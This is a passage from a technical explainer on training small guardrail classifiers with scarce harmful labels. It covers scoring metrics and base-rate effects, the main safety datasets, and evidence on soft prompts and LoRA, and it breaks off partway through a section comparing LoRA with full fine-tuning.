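# Training small guardrail models with few labelled harmful examples

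## What a guardrail model is and how labelled data is counted

A guardrail model, or guard, is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system such as a chatbot and labels a user's request or the system's reply as safe or unsafe. Many guards also name the rule broken. An input guard screens requests before the main model processes them, and an output guard screens replies before they reach the user. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current guards made in partnership with NVIDIA, blocking a request early saves the cost of running the main model, while an output guard can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. Some products use only one of the two, and a single guard can also score a request and its reply in one call.

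Many guards are language models retrained for this one job. Meta's Llama Guard models generate the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the categories violated. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) cut the model's output layer from roughly 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) to the 20 needed for these answers. Other guards have a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one score per class. The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags every text that scores above it.

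A guard "rejects" a request only in the sense that it returns an unsafe verdict. The software around it determines whether that leads to a block, a warning or a human review. Training a chatbot to decline requests is different because it changes the model that writes the answers. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes external guards as a useful supplement to that kind of training because they leave the main model alone. Judging harm and detecting refusal are also separate tasks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A helpful answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a verdict on the reply's harmfulness can't tell them apart.

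A guard runs on every request, which is the main reason to keep it small. Small here means roughly 14 million to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fedorov and colleagues' compressed guard has 1.1 billion parameters, takes up 440 megabytes and runs on an ordinary Android phone. Developers can train a guard by full fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, or they can leave most of the model frozen. LoRA trains two small matrices beside each frozen one, a soft prompt is a short trainable sequence placed before the input, and a probe is a small classifier on the frozen model's internal activations. All these methods need labelled examples, which are texts that a person or another model has marked safe or unsafe.

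### Why harmful labels are scarce

Harmful requests make up a tiny part of ordinary traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's moderation classifier, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content with threats in 0.017% (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). At that rate for self-harm, a team would have to label about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 examples.

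Active learning partly solves this problem. An existing classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled text, and people label the items that are most likely to be harmful according to their scores, or whose scores are most uncertain. About 40% of the items that Markov and colleagues selected this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. But the method needs a first classifier that already works to some degree, and kinds of harm to which that classifier gives clearly low scores will mostly go unlabelled.

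Judging the items is also slow. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a team of 12 annotators gave each item at least three readings and agreed about 74% of the time. Four researchers on the ToxicChat project labelled its real chatbot prompts themselves, because the texts were sensitive and could contain personal details. Some harms take specialist knowledge to recognise. Choi and colleagues cite a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a risk-based reduction in an asset's stated value, so the request amounts to help with misrepresentation. An annotator who did not know this would probably mark it as harmless.

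Each label records a judgment under a particular policy, so when the policy changes, some old labels become wrong even though the texts are the same. Under OpenAI's taxonomy, "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues note that the same sentence may be acceptable in fiction. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution", a label that a strict operator can treat as unsafe and a permissive one as safe. One response to policy changes is to include the list of categories in the guard's input, as in *Llama Guard* (2023), the 7-billion-parameter model that began Meta's series. An operator can then edit the list without collecting a new training set, but someone still has to label examples to check whether the guard follows the edited version.

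The widely used open guards were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026). Some guards have been trained on more than 100,000.

### The datasets

Seven collections recur in research on small guards, some for training and some only for testing.

Aegis 2.0, from Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA, contains 34,248 items. About half are standalone prompts, and the rest are prompts with a model's reply. The prompts come from existing collections. Annotators sorted them into 12 main categories of harm, and the team later added 9 finer categories.

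WildGuardMix, from Rao and colleagues, has 86,759 training items, most of them synthetic (written by a language model). Its test set, WildGuardTest, has 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each labelled by three human annotators. The research institute Ai2 released the dataset together with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guardrail model trained on it.

*WildTeaming at Scale* introduces WildJailbreak, a larger, wholly synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Each prompt is either harmful or harmless, and either direct or adversarial. Adversarial prompts are written as jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in form.

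ToxicChat consists of 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in the spring of 2023. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found 7.1% of them toxic.

Markov and colleagues published the OpenAI Moderation test set with their classifier. It contains web text and model-written text labelled under OpenAI's own taxonomy, so it tests agreement with that taxonomy as much as general skill at detecting harmful text.

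*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for false alarms with 250 handwritten safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as "kill a Python process". It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, such as "kill a person". The prompts were designed to test chatbots' refusals, but they also work for guardrail models.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does the same on a larger scale. It used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and kept those that a majority of three other models classified as safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, plus about 600 toxic prompts to catch models that accept everything.

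### Scoring a guard

Nearly all the metrics use four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items the guard flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items it lets through. False positives (FP) are harmless items it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items it lets through.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The miss rate is 1 − recall.
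- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the guard flags. Over-refusal is this same fraction on a set of harmless prompts, usually ones chosen because they look harmful.
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], the average of the accuracy on harmful items and the accuracy on harmless ones.
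- ROC-AUC = P(score of a random harmful item > score of a random harmless item), with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, so it measures how well the guard ranks texts.

The term "over-refusal" comes from work on chatbots. Cui and colleagues use it for a model that refuses to help even though a safe and plausible answer exists. A false alarm from a guard that blocks requests has the same effect on the user, although the guard itself does not refuse in this sense.

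Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Alderete and colleagues point out that a model answering "safe" to every ToxicChat prompt would score 92.7% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

Rarity also does something less obvious to precision. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, 1% of them harmful, and the guard has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Of 585 flagged requests only 90 are harmful, so precision is about 15%. The same guard on a test set that is half harmful looks like a different product:

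| | 1% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests among 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Caught | 90 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| F1 | 26% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Most guard datasets are much closer to the right-hand column than to the left. After Alderete and colleagues removed duplicates, 52.8% of Aegis 2.0's test split was unsafe. An F1 score from such a set is a poor guide to how many flags an operator would have to sort through, and F1 scores aren't comparable between sets with different shares of harmful items. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on that share, but it completely hides the large number of false alarms an operator would face.

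The 5% false positive rate in the example is close to the 4.0% that Fedorov and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on Meta's internal English test, where its F1 was 0.939. If that rate held on the 10,000 requests above, the guard would raise 396 false alarms and correctly flag at most 100 harmful requests, so precision could not exceed about 20%. To reach 50% precision with 90% recall, a guard would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%.

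### Measuring takes labels as well

A team with few harmful examples has to divide them between training and testing, and the testing side needs more than one might expect. Suppose a guard makes no mistake on n harmful test items. If its true miss rate is p and the items are independent draws, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

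(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 80 harmful test items and no misses, the bound is 3/80, or just under 4%, so a guard with a perfect score could still let through one harmful request in 27. With no misses, a bound of 1% takes about 300 items, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. With one miss in n items, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n, and a bound of 1% takes about 475 items.

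Those counts include only harmful items. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a team that samples at random must label about 30,000 requests to find 300 harmful ones. For the same assurance in each of Aegis 2.0's 12 main categories, it needs 3,600 harmful test items. The bound also assumes independent draws, and 300 rewrites of 30 original prompts carry less information than 300 separate prompts. It applies only to the kind of request in the test set, so it doesn't cover a new style of jailbreak.

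The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, although harmless prompts are much easier to find. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, a guard with a true over-refusal rate of 10% can score from about 6% to 14% by chance. Alderete and colleagues preferred OR-Bench because 250 prompts can't separate models whose over-refusal rates differ by only a few percentage points.

### What a label count includes

The number of examples given in a paper's abstract can refer to several different quantities. ToxicChat, for example, contains 10,166 prompts. Lin and colleagues used Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, to set aside 4,668 prompts with very low scores, which they counted as non-toxic. People labelled at most 5,687 prompts. Only about 720 prompts are toxic, and the dataset is split randomly into halves for training and testing, so a guard trained on it learns from about 360 toxic examples. That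 guard could fairly be described as trained on 5,083 labelled prompts or on 360 harmful examples, but the second description is usually more informative when harmful examples are scarce.

The texts in a dataset and their labels can each come from people or from models. WildGuardTest has synthetic texts with human labels. ToxicChat has texts written by people, but nearly half of its labels come from an automatic score. OR-Bench has texts and labels that were both produced by models.

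Model labels are cheap but contain errors. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and filter replies in the WildGuardMix training set, then had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of items for the harmfulness of the prompt and on 82% for the harmfulness of the response. GPT-4's errors don't explain all of the disagreement, because people also disagree with each other. On the test set, the human annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, of only 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses. Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert labels and measured 93% accuracy. They estimate that if a tenth of prompts are toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that pass it are toxic. If a guard model correctly flags one of those prompts, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

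Human labels can also be fewer than they seem. Aegis 2.0 reports 86,736 human annotations. At three per item, these cover at most 28,912 of its 34,248 items. The remainder is close to the 5,200 refusals that Ghosh and colleagues generated with a model and added to the set. People labelled whole conversations, so when they voted a conversation unsafe, three language models decided whether the reply itself was unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues chose those models and their prompts by how well the models' labels matched WildGuard's. Some of Aegis 2.0's response labels therefore depend indirectly on WildGuardMix, which no count of Aegis 2.0 labels includes.

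Validation examples also shape the result, even though the model never trains on them. Developers use their labels to choose a learning rate (the size of each training step), decide which saved version of the model to keep, and set the threshold. In their active-learning experiment, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples and added about 2,000 in each of three rounds, for a total of about 12,000. They tracked progress on about 5,500 more, which brings the label budget to about 17,500. Choosing settings on the test set instead saves labels but makes the test results unreliable. In an early search over learning rates, Alderete and colleagues calculated that picking the best rate on the test split could by itself produce a gain of about one percentage point.

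Duplicates and damaged rows lower the count again. Alderete and colleagues audited the released Aegis 2.0 files and found 30,007 training rows. Of these, 911 had redacted prompts and one was empty, leaving 29,095. One file of refusal examples repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts that were already in the training data. Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 shared a prompt with the training set, and 34 of those had opposite labels in the two sets.

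### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance on a fixed test set against the number of training examples. A curve that is still rising at its right-hand end suggests that more labels of the same kind would help, and a flat one suggests that the money should be spent elsewhere. A single score can't show which is the case. The more careful method is to train a separate model on each of several nested subsets. Testing one model at several points during training takes less compute, and Alderete and colleagues did this after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 29,095 rows. When training sets are small, the random choice of examples can change a score by more than the extra data does, so each point needs several runs.

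Labelled examples aren't interchangeable, although the horizontal axis counts them all equally. Lin and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa-base on ToxicChat's training half, on each of six older toxicity datasets, and on all six together, then tested every version on ToxicChat prompts. The version trained in domain, on data from the same source as the test, reached an F1 of 72.1%. The best version trained on a single older dataset, which contained abusive messages to conversational systems, reached 51.6%. Training on all six older datasets together gave 42.7%.

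## Soft prompts trained on 80 examples

Lin and colleagues' results favour training a guard on data from its own domain, but a small organisation can rarely label thousands of its own texts. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* that it may not need to. They trained classifiers for offensive and unhealthy comments on 10 to 2,000 labelled texts, and concluded that 80 could be enough to match the best earlier results. They expected that one person could write such a dataset and revise the classifier within a day.

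The claim about soft prompts trained on 80 examples holds for some of the tasks tested, and only for a very large model. The result also relied on several hundred labels that are not counted in the 80.

### How prompt-tuning works

The method is prompt-tuning, which *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced as a way to adapt a language model without changing its weights. A language model turns each token of its input into an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. A written prompt adds words before the input, so it can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. Prompt-tuning instead adds a soft prompt, a set of vectors that can take any value, and training searches for values that lead the model to the right answers.

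Let X be the matrix of n input embeddings, each of length e, and let P be a matrix of p trainable vectors of the same length. The model processes the combined (p + n) × e matrix [P; X] just as it would process ordinary text. For a training text with the correct label y, the cross-entropy loss is

L(P) = −log Pr(y | [P; X]).

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation through the frozen layers calculates how a small change to each number in P would change the loss. The optimiser then adjusts only P. After several passes over the labelled texts, the developer saves P and places it before every text the model classifies.

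To get a score, Mozes and colleagues looked at the tokens that stand for the two classes. For news comments they added a question such as "Is the text above hostile?" and compared the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The calculation leaves out all other tokens. The result is between 0 and 1, and an operator can set a threshold on it as with any other guard.

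A soft prompt of p vectors, each of length e, has p × e trainable parameters. Mozes and colleagues used 10 vectors for most of their tasks. That gives 40,960 parameters for T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model with embeddings of length 4,096, and 81,920 for PaLM 62B, a larger Google model with embeddings of length 8,192. At four bytes per parameter, the larger prompt takes up about 330 kilobytes. One copy of the frozen model can therefore serve many classifiers, each with its own soft prompt. Lester and colleagues point out that requests for different tasks can share a batch.

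The soft prompt probably needs few labels because the frozen model already distinguishes offensive from inoffensive text, and the prompt only has to make its answers reflect that distinction. PaLM's scores with no training, given below, support this. The low number of trainable parameters is a weaker explanation, because 81,920 parameters trained on 80 labels is still 1,024 parameters per label.

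### The tasks and the baselines

The study covers seven datasets with 15 yes-or-no labelling schemes. Five of the datasets concern offensive dialogue. Three of these come from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) and are named after ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue research platform. For the Standard set, crowdworkers wrote messages they considered offensive. For the Adversarial set, they had to write offensive messages that an existing classifier marked as safe. For the Multi set, they wrote offensive replies in a conversation, because a sentence that looks harmless alone can be cruel in context. Each set has 24,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples, with nine safe messages for every offensive one.

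The other two dialogue datasets are versions of Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, or BAD, from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). To build it, crowdworkers tried to get a chatbot to say something offensive and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Mozes and colleagues kept only the last two utterances of a conversation (BAD-2) or the last four (BAD-4).

Seven more labelling schemes come from the Unhealthy Comment Corpus, 44,355 comments from the website of a Canadian newspaper. Crowdworkers labelled each comment as healthy or unhealthy overall and also labelled it for six attributes, such as hostility and sarcasm. The last three come from the team's own dataset, Neutral Responses, which contains 150 answers to questions on controversial topics. Three experts judged whether each answer covered several perspectives, stayed neutral and was well explained.

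The team trained soft prompts on 10, 20, 50, 80, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, but stopped at 100 for Neutral Responses. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the scores. In the dialogue and comment experiments, half the examples in each training set were positive (offensive or unhealthy), so a set of 80 had 40 of them.

The most direct baseline was in-context learning, in which the developer pastes labelled examples into the prompt as ordinary text, followed by the text to be judged, without changing any parameters. Mozes and colleagues tried 0, 6 and 12 examples, but 80 did not fit into the models' context windows. The study therefore can't show whether tuning on 80 examples works better than pasting the same 80 into the prompt. Later models with longer context windows would allow that comparison.

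A second baseline was BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, fully fine-tuned on each complete training set. For a third, Perspective API, the team tried eight of its scores at ten thresholds each and reported the best of the 80 combinations, which favours Perspective.

### What 80 and 2,000 examples achieved

The table gives F1 on offensive messages in the dialogue datasets. The BERT scores come from Dinan and colleagues. The last row is the calculated F1 of a classifier that flags every message. One message in ten is offensive, so this classifier has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.2/1.1, or 0.18.

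| | Standard | Adversarial | Multi | BAD-2 | BAD-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, 6 or 12 examples in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 | – | – |
| T5 XXL, soft prompt, 80 examples | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| T5 XXL, soft prompt, 2,000 examples | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt, 80 examples | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
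| PaLM 62B, soft prompt, 2,000 examples | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flagging everything | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | – | – |

For the news comments, Mozes and colleagues reported ROC-AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.50:

| | PaLM 62B, examples in the prompt | BERT, full fine-tuning | T5 XXL, 80 | T5 XXL, 2,000 | PaLM 62B, 80 | PaLM 62B, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
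| Condescending | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Dismissive | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Generalisation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Hostile | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sarcastic | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Unhealthy overall | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Ten of these tasks have a BERT score for comparison. PaLM with 80 examples beat BERT on five, tied on one and lost on four. With 2,000 examples, it beat BERT on all ten. Five hundred examples were enough to beat BERT on all six specific comment attributes, and 10 were enough for generalisation and sarcasm. So "80 examples match the state of the art" is a fair summary of the average task, but an operator could not count on it for a new policy.

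The soft prompt trained on 80 examples outperformed in-context learning on 12 of the 15 schemes, including all three in Neutral Responses. On the comment attributes where it did better, it gained one to five points of AUC over a dozen or fewer pasted examples. On the Standard dialogue set, the pasted examples did slightly better. The soft prompt's advantage was much clearer on the Adversarial and Multi sets and on BAD-4, where it gained at least 10 points of F1.

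PaLM also kept improving after 80 examples, with F1 rising from 0.77 at 80 to 0.91 at 2,000 on the Adversarial set and from 0.71 to 0.81 on Multi. In the Adversarial set, 10% of messages are offensive. If the classifier trained on 80 examples had 77% precision and 77% recall there, its precision would fall to about 23% on traffic with 1% offensive messages.

### Why T5 XXL failed with 80 examples

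By contrast, T5 XXL scored 0.18 on the Standard and Adversarial sets with 80 examples. It needed about 500 examples to overtake BERT on Adversarial and 2,000 on Standard. On Multi and both versions of BAD, it never matched PaLM's in-context results. Mozes and colleagues conclude that larger models need far fewer labels, and suggest that prompt-tuning follows a kind of scaling law.

T5's low scores suggest that it had mostly learned to answer "offensive". A model that flags every message gets an F1 of 0.18, and T5's average scores match this on all three ParlAI sets, although the averages could hide a mixture of behaviours across the three seeds. The paper attributes the low scores to a bias towards predicting the majority class, but a model that always answered "safe" would have an F1 of 0 because it would catch nothing.

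The number of training steps may explain part of this. The team trained for 20 passes over the data, with a batch size of 32 for T5 and 4 for PaLM. With 80 examples, T5's soft prompt gets at most 60 updates, while PaLM's gets 400. With 500 examples, T5's prompt gets about 320 updates, close to PaLM's 400, and T5 also passed BERT on the Adversarial set at this number of examples. Lester and colleagues trained their prompts for 30,000 steps.

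Neutral Responses provides a partial check because both models trained on it for 1,000 steps, whatever the sample size. With 80 examples, T5 XXL equalled PaLM on covering several perspectives (AUC 0.94) and neutrality (0.96). On the third attribute, whether an answer was well explained, T5 XXL scored 0.76 and PaLM 0.88. Neutral Responses may have been an easier task or had better labels, as Mozes and colleagues suggest, and the optimiser settings also differed. The experiments don't separate the effect of having few labels from that of having few training steps, so they are weak evidence that an 11-billion-parameter model needs 500 labels where a 62-billion-parameter model needs 80.

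### The labels behind the 80

In the dialogue and comment experiments, the team measured the loss on 500 further labelled examples after each of the 20 training passes and kept the version of the soft prompt with the lowest loss. An "80-example" classifier therefore used 580 labelled examples. If the 500 had the same proportion of offensive messages as the full dataset, the ParlAI sets supplied about 50 offensive messages for choosing a version, more than the 40 used for training.

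Mozes and colleagues report no run without those labels, so it is unknown how much the result depended on them. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) suggests that the effect can matter. It tested how well methods perform when developers choose settings using only the few examples they claim to use. For one leading method, performance fell by 2–10% across eight tasks, and the chosen settings often did much worse than settings picked at random. The loss here might be smaller, because choosing among 20 saved versions is a more limited selection than choosing all the settings.

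Neutral Responses provides the strongest evidence that 80 labels can work without a large validation set. Its team fixed the number of training steps in advance and does not describe choosing among saved versions, yet PaLM reached AUCs of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88. However, the dataset has only 150 answers, so at most 70 remained for testing. The answers cover only 75 topics, and a random split would put answers on the same topic in both the training and test sets.

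Balanced sampling takes a lot of labelling when positive examples are rare. Only 2.1% of the training comments in the Unhealthy Comment Corpus contain an unfair generalisation, and 2.6% are hostile. Mozes and colleagues could draw 40 positive examples of each because crowdworkers had already labelled the whole corpus. A team starting from unlabelled comments would have to read about 1,900 to find 40 generalisations, or about 1,500 to find 40 hostile comments. Writing the positive examples by hand, as Mozes and colleagues did for Neutral Responses, avoids the search, but handwritten examples may not resemble what users send. The researchers also warn that a dataset written by one person can carry that person's biases into the classifier, though they add that a small dataset is easier to review and correct.

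The comparison also undercounts BERT's training data. Dinan and colleagues trained their BERT models on 114,656 labelled Wikipedia comments at the same time as the ParlAI sets, and they also trained their model for the Multi set on the single-message sets. However, only 2,400 of the 24,000 examples in each ParlAI training set are offensive. Offensive examples matter most, and counting only those, the ratio to PaLM's sample is 60 to 1 rather than 300 to 1.

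### What the comparison with BERT can support

The comparison is between different models as well as different methods. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and PaLM 62B has more than 500 times as many. Mozes and colleagues state that their approach needs up to 1,300 times fewer parameters, but this counts only the trainable ones. Judging each message still uses all 62 billion. At two bytes each, they take up 124 gigabytes of memory, so PaLM is far too large to count as a small guard. An operator who already runs such a model as its chatbot could add a soft prompt with almost no extra storage, but each request would still require an extra pass through the large model.

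With 80 examples, PaLM led BERT by 9 points on the Adversarial set, but that set may also be unusually hard for BERT. To create it, crowdworkers kept trying until a BERT classifier marked their offensive message as safe. On the Standard set, which had no such filter, BERT scored slightly higher than PaLM (0.88 versus 0.87).

Another weakness of all three ParlAI sets is that the safe messages come from an existing collection of small talk between strangers about their interests, while the offensive ones come from crowdworkers asked to offend. A classifier can gain some of its score from differences in topic and style between the two sources, and it can't rely on those differences in real traffic.

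None of the tasks involves harmful requests to an assistant. Detecting offensive messages is a different job, because a guard should flag a polite question about making a weapon but not necessarily an insult that asks for nothing dangerous. BAD comes closest to a guard's job, since people try to make a chatbot misbehave and the task is to judge whether its reply is acceptable. PaLM's lowest dialogue scores were also on BAD, at 0.60 and 0.65 with 80 examples and no more than 0.70 with 2,000. Mozes and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, so their scores don't measure how a soft prompt would handle an unfamiliar kind of message.

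### Soft prompts on smaller models

Lester and colleagues had already found that the performance of prompt-tuning depends heavily on model size. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the smaller T5 models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. Smaller models were also more sensitive to the prompt's length and starting values. Some mid-sized frozen models that had never trained on ordinary continuous text failed to produce a valid label on many tasks. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, likewise reports that prompt-tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning at around 10 billion parameters. However, these comparisons used whole training sets. With only 80 labels, full fine-tuning also performs worse, and Mozes and colleagues noticed that it could overfit.

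In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) tested small models directly on toxic text. They trained soft prompts on three T5 models of roughly 60 to 770 million parameters, using 500 human-labelled examples from each of four datasets. They balanced the classes, so a classifier that flags everything scores an F1 of 0.667.

| | HateXplain | HateCheck | SBIC | MHS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
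| T5-small | 0.624 | 0.865 | 0.772 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| T5-base | 0.666 | 0.897 | 0.782 | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| T5-large | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.764 | 0.644 | 0.679 |

On SBIC, a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist forums, all three models clearly learned something from 500 labels. On HateXplain, none of them beat the score for flagging everything, and T5-large beat it on only one of the four datasets. Larger model size did not help in this range. With the full training sets, T5-base averaged about 0.80 on the same four datasets, so it reached most of that score with the first 500 labels.

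He et al. also tested T5-base on datasets other than the one its soft prompt was trained on. Of the 20 combinations, only 3 scored above 0.667, and the lowest scored 0.297. Lester et al. had found soft prompts more robust than full fine-tuning when the domain changes, but the toxicity results show that this robustness may help little when two datasets define the harm differently. He et al. recommend labelling a small sample from the new source instead of reusing an old prompt.

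The lowest label counts on a small model come from Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, who worked on hate speech in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. They combined fixed words with trainable vectors on a multilingual BERT of under 200 million parameters. F1 rose from 0.60 with 32 labels to 0.65 with 64 and 0.69 with 128. A fixed template with no trainable vectors reached 0.68 with 128 labels, so the soft prompt added almost nothing. (The 0.87 that the abstract gives for the combined prompt does not appear in the detailed results.)

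It is unclear how many labels that study used. According to one description, the validation set was the same size as the training set, which would make 256 labels in total in the largest experiment. But the published algorithm chooses the better of two runs using every remaining example in an 80% split of 72,771 comments, or about 58,000.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a guard under 8 billion parameters that learned a soft prompt for detecting harmful requests to an assistant from a few dozen or a few hundred labels. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) is related, but it uses soft prompts to transfer a guard's protective effect into the assistant itself, so that a device no longer has to run a separate guard.

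Google's demonstration *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) uses LoRA instead of soft prompts to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. Depending on the number of passes over the data, F1 was 0.78 to 0.80 with 200 labels, 0.77 to 0.81 with 400 and 0.83 to 0.84 with 800. ROC-AUC rose more steadily, from at most 0.81 with 200 labels to 0.85 with 400 and 0.88 with 800. The code has no separate validation set, and the test set has only about 200 comments, too few to tell the 200-label and 400-label models apart by F1. Google's *Agile Classifiers*, a guide for developers last updated in January 2026, still presents the method with the 200-label and 800-label scores.

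## LoRA against full fine-tuning of a 400-million-parameter classifier

Soft prompts leave a model's internals unchanged and work poorly on many small models. LoRA, the method in Google's Gemma demonstration, also freezes the original weights, but it adds a trainable correction inside the model's layers. Alderete and colleagues at Fiddler AI ran an unusually well-controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on a guardrail task. With tuned learning rates, the two methods were equally accurate on familiar prompts, but all the trained classifiers did badly on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful. The smallest training set had 4,000 rows, so the study can't show whether LoRA needs fewer labels. Most other evidence on that question comes from general language tasks.

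### How LoRA works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large matrices. Let W be one of them, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The layer then uses

W′ = W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + sB(Ax). A reduces the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a correction for each of the d outputs.

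The number r, called the rank, limits how varied the corrections can be. At rank 1, every input gets a correction in the same direction, and only its size and sign differ. At rank 16, each correction is a mixture of 16 directions. The two thin matrices together have r(d + k) parameters. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 trainable parameters, about 3% of the 1,048,576 in W. At rank 512, the two counts would be equal.

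Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the first version of the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

∂L/∂B = s·g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = s·Bᵀg·xᵀ.

The gradient for A is zero while B is zero, so the first step changes only B. After training, the developer can add sBA to W permanently, which leaves a model of the original size and speed. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapter (the pair A and B) separate and switch it on and off.

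LoRA saves memory because the optimiser has far fewer numbers to track. Training with AdamW, a common optimiser, requires storing each trained parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, full fine-tuning of a model with 396 million parameters takes about 6.3 gigabytes. LoRA with 8.1 million trainable parameters takes about 1.7 gigabytes, most of it for the frozen weights. Both methods need more memory for the intermediate results of each batch. A saved adapter takes up about 32 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

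Earlier results are mixed on whether LoRA is less accurate than full fine-tuning. In the studies that Alderete and colleagues review, LoRA at ranks 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but averaged 1.96 points lower across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a far smaller model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when it adapted only two of the attention matrices, but matched it when it adapted every linear layer.

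### The controlled comparison

Many comparisons of the two methods also change the model, the data or the amount of tuning. To avoid this, Alderete and colleagues used a matched pair of 400-million-parameter models from the Ettin suite. One is an encoder, in which every token can draw on the words to its left and right. The other is a decoder, which processes text from left to right and can generate it. The developers of Ettin trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

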